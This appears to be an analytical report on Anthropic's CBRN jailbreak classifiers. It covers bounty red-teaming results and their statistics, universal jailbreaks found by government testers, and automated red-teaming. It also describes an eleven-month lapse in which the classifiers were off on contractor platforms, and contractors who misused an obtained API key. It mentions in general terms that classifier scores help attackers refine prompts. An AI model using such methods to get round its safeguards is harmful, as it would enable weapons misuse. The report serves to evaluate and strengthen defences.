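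Even if they do, the early fallbacks are weak evidence against the cascade, because Anthropic had drawn the boundary to include a lot of harmless biology, which even a perfectly accurate classifier would have flagged.

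## How well the system has withstood attack

Anthropic tested its classifiers on stored attacks and also paid red-teamers to attack four of its systems live, in separate campaigns. The systems ranged from a rebuilt version of the 2025 classifiers to the final design with the probe.

### How the bounty worked

Each participant received access to the guarded model and eight questions about CBRN weapons. Participants had to find a single strategy that would make the model answer all eight in detail. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, and the maximum was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

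Language models graded each attacker's answer by checking how many items it covered on a rubric, a list of the key information that a detailed answer should contain. A language model wrote the rubric for each question from answers that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had collected from a model without safeguards. An attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on at least six of the eight questions.

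The score counts the items an answer covers, so an answer with half the score may give more or less than half the help. It could pass while leaving out the one step that a novice can't work out alone, or fail while including it.

The campaigns differed in size, so the researchers mainly compare them by high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. They count only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since the others may not have been red-teaming.

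### Four campaigns

The counts and rates below come from the paper, which gives no margins of error. The 95% intervals were calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 4 |
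| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 1 |
| Cascade without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its rate is about a quarter of the old system's. Anthropic bases its claim that the final system is the most robust of the four mainly on this comparison.

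The discovery times are harder to interpret. On the old system, the four attacks that passed on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only one in the final system took 30.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that red-teamers took 30 hours to find a first vulnerability in the exchange classifier, the longest for any of the four systems. But this time also tends to be longer when a campaign is small and finds few vulnerabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of red-teaming.

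The paper's abstract on the ICLR 2026 website describes the cascade without probes as the production system. The abstract gives a refusal rate of 0.036% and about 560,000 red-teaming queries, which match the cascade's results in the full paper, so its claims about robustness don't apply to the system with the probe.

### What the counts can support

The intervals in the table overlap widely, and the final system's extends to 0.028, well above the old system's measured rate. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the systems directly.

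Suppose the old and final systems were equally hard to break. The two campaigns found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities between them, and the final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22.2%. Each vulnerability would then have a 22.2% chance of falling in the final system's campaign. The chance that at most one of the 14 would do so is

$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

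Even with no improvement, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time. If the one successful red-teamer had not found the single vulnerability in the final system, the figure would have been 3%, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a difference.

The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier against the old system, so that campaign alone does not firmly establish that the exchange classifier halved the vulnerability rate, which was Anthropic's reason for adopting it. For the final system against the cascade, the calculation gives 51%. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the red-teamers found one. The live tests therefore provide almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, though they are consistent with the final system being about as robust as the cascade at an eighth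 of the compute.

The evidence is stronger for reading both sides of the conversation, as all three newer systems do. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old system. A gap this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The result deserves some caution because this is one of several possible groupings and makes sense only in light of the results, though it does fit the explanation for why the old design failed.

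All these calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because vulnerabilities may not be independent. One person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, and someone who finds a working attack can submit a variation of it.

The campaigns also involved different underlying models, and the counts can't be corrected for this. The old system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't think this matters much, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

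Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the cascade, and kept the changes for the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. These changes should have helped the attackers or made them try harder, so the two later systems probably faced a harder test.

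Another change has the opposite effect. Participants in the earlier campaigns used API credits to send queries, but those in the later ones didn't need them. People who can query freely are likely to send more queries for each good idea, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the defence is no stronger. Participants in the final campaign averaged about 114 queries an hour, so scripts probably sent many of them. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of human effort, and it isn't clear whether the changes together make the later systems look better or worse than they are.

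### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, meaning an attack that passes on all eight questions. But their general definition requires success on only a majority of questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system passed on six or seven of the eight, so it seems to meet the general definition.

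The stricter standard makes practical sense because someone building a weapon may need every step. But eight questions are too few to distinguish an attack that works on all such questions from one that works on nearly all of them. If each question were tried once, an attack that succeeds on 90% of such questions would have a 57% chance of failing on at least one of the eight. A real attacker can also rephrase a question or look elsewhere for the missing answer.

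### Attackers with more time, access or automation

The bounty for the cascade produced no attack that passed on all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that system, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. So a bounty that produces no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists, and this also applies to the final system. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the version with the probe.

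Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies that test AI systems, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked several earlier versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment.

Anthropic gave these testers models without safeguards, internal documents about the defences, and direct access to the classifiers' scores, none of which an ordinary attacker has. A score is much more useful to an attacker than a refusal because it shows whether a change to a prompt has helped, even when the system still blocks the prompt.

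The government teams found more than one universal jailbreak. Anthropic responded to one of them by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching the specific attack. It doesn't name the new structure, but this could plausibly be the exchange classifier, which addresses the same general weakness. The testers also built an automated system that repeatedly refined a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

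All this is Anthropic's account from September 2025, four months before the company published the probe system. The 2026 paper thanks both government bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the classifiers, but doesn't give separate results for them.

Anthropic has since automated this work itself. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, it compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of production classifiers, making 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

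Vulnerability rates from human red-teaming are a weak guide to how long a defence would hold against automated attacks. One red-teamer, working under a particular bounty, needed 30 hours to find an attack on the final system. An attacker with an automated system might need much less time and could try many more ideas at once.

How much less is unknown. Anthropic hasn't said how many queries its system used, or whether the system had access to the classifiers' scores or other information outsiders would lack. It also hasn't said which designs the three generations used, so it is unclear whether the result applies to the cascade with a probe. Beating the best human submission also doesn't show that the system found a universal jailbreak, because the best submission on a given question may have been poor. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

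Anthropic could also use the same tool for defence. If it can attack a new classifier thoroughly in two days, it can find and fix weaknesses before release instead of waiting months for the results of a bounty. Running the same automated attack on each generation would also allow a fairer comparison than four campaigns with different rules and participants.

### When the classifiers do not run

These results hold only when the classifiers are running. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that faults in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes acted as jailbreaks during development and red-teaming. They recommend testing the whole system, since even a perfect classifier is useless if a configuration error disables it.

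Anthropic disclosed a fault of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from the classifiers' first deployment in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

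A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic deliberately exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, with controls on who gets this access. But outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop people who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

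The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

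The review is weakest for the transcripts that looked like red-teaming, where Anthropic's own account suggests an attacker could have hidden. Someone who took a red-teaming job to get weapons information would have produced such transcripts, and staff read only 30 of the 378. Even if none of those 30 showed misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could have done so, at the 95% confidence level. The first pass also relied on a model to recognise harmful requests, including any disguised ones.

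The Next Web also describes a smaller failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

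After finding the eleven-month gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. It also now thinks other undiscovered faults of this kind are more likely than it had previously believed.
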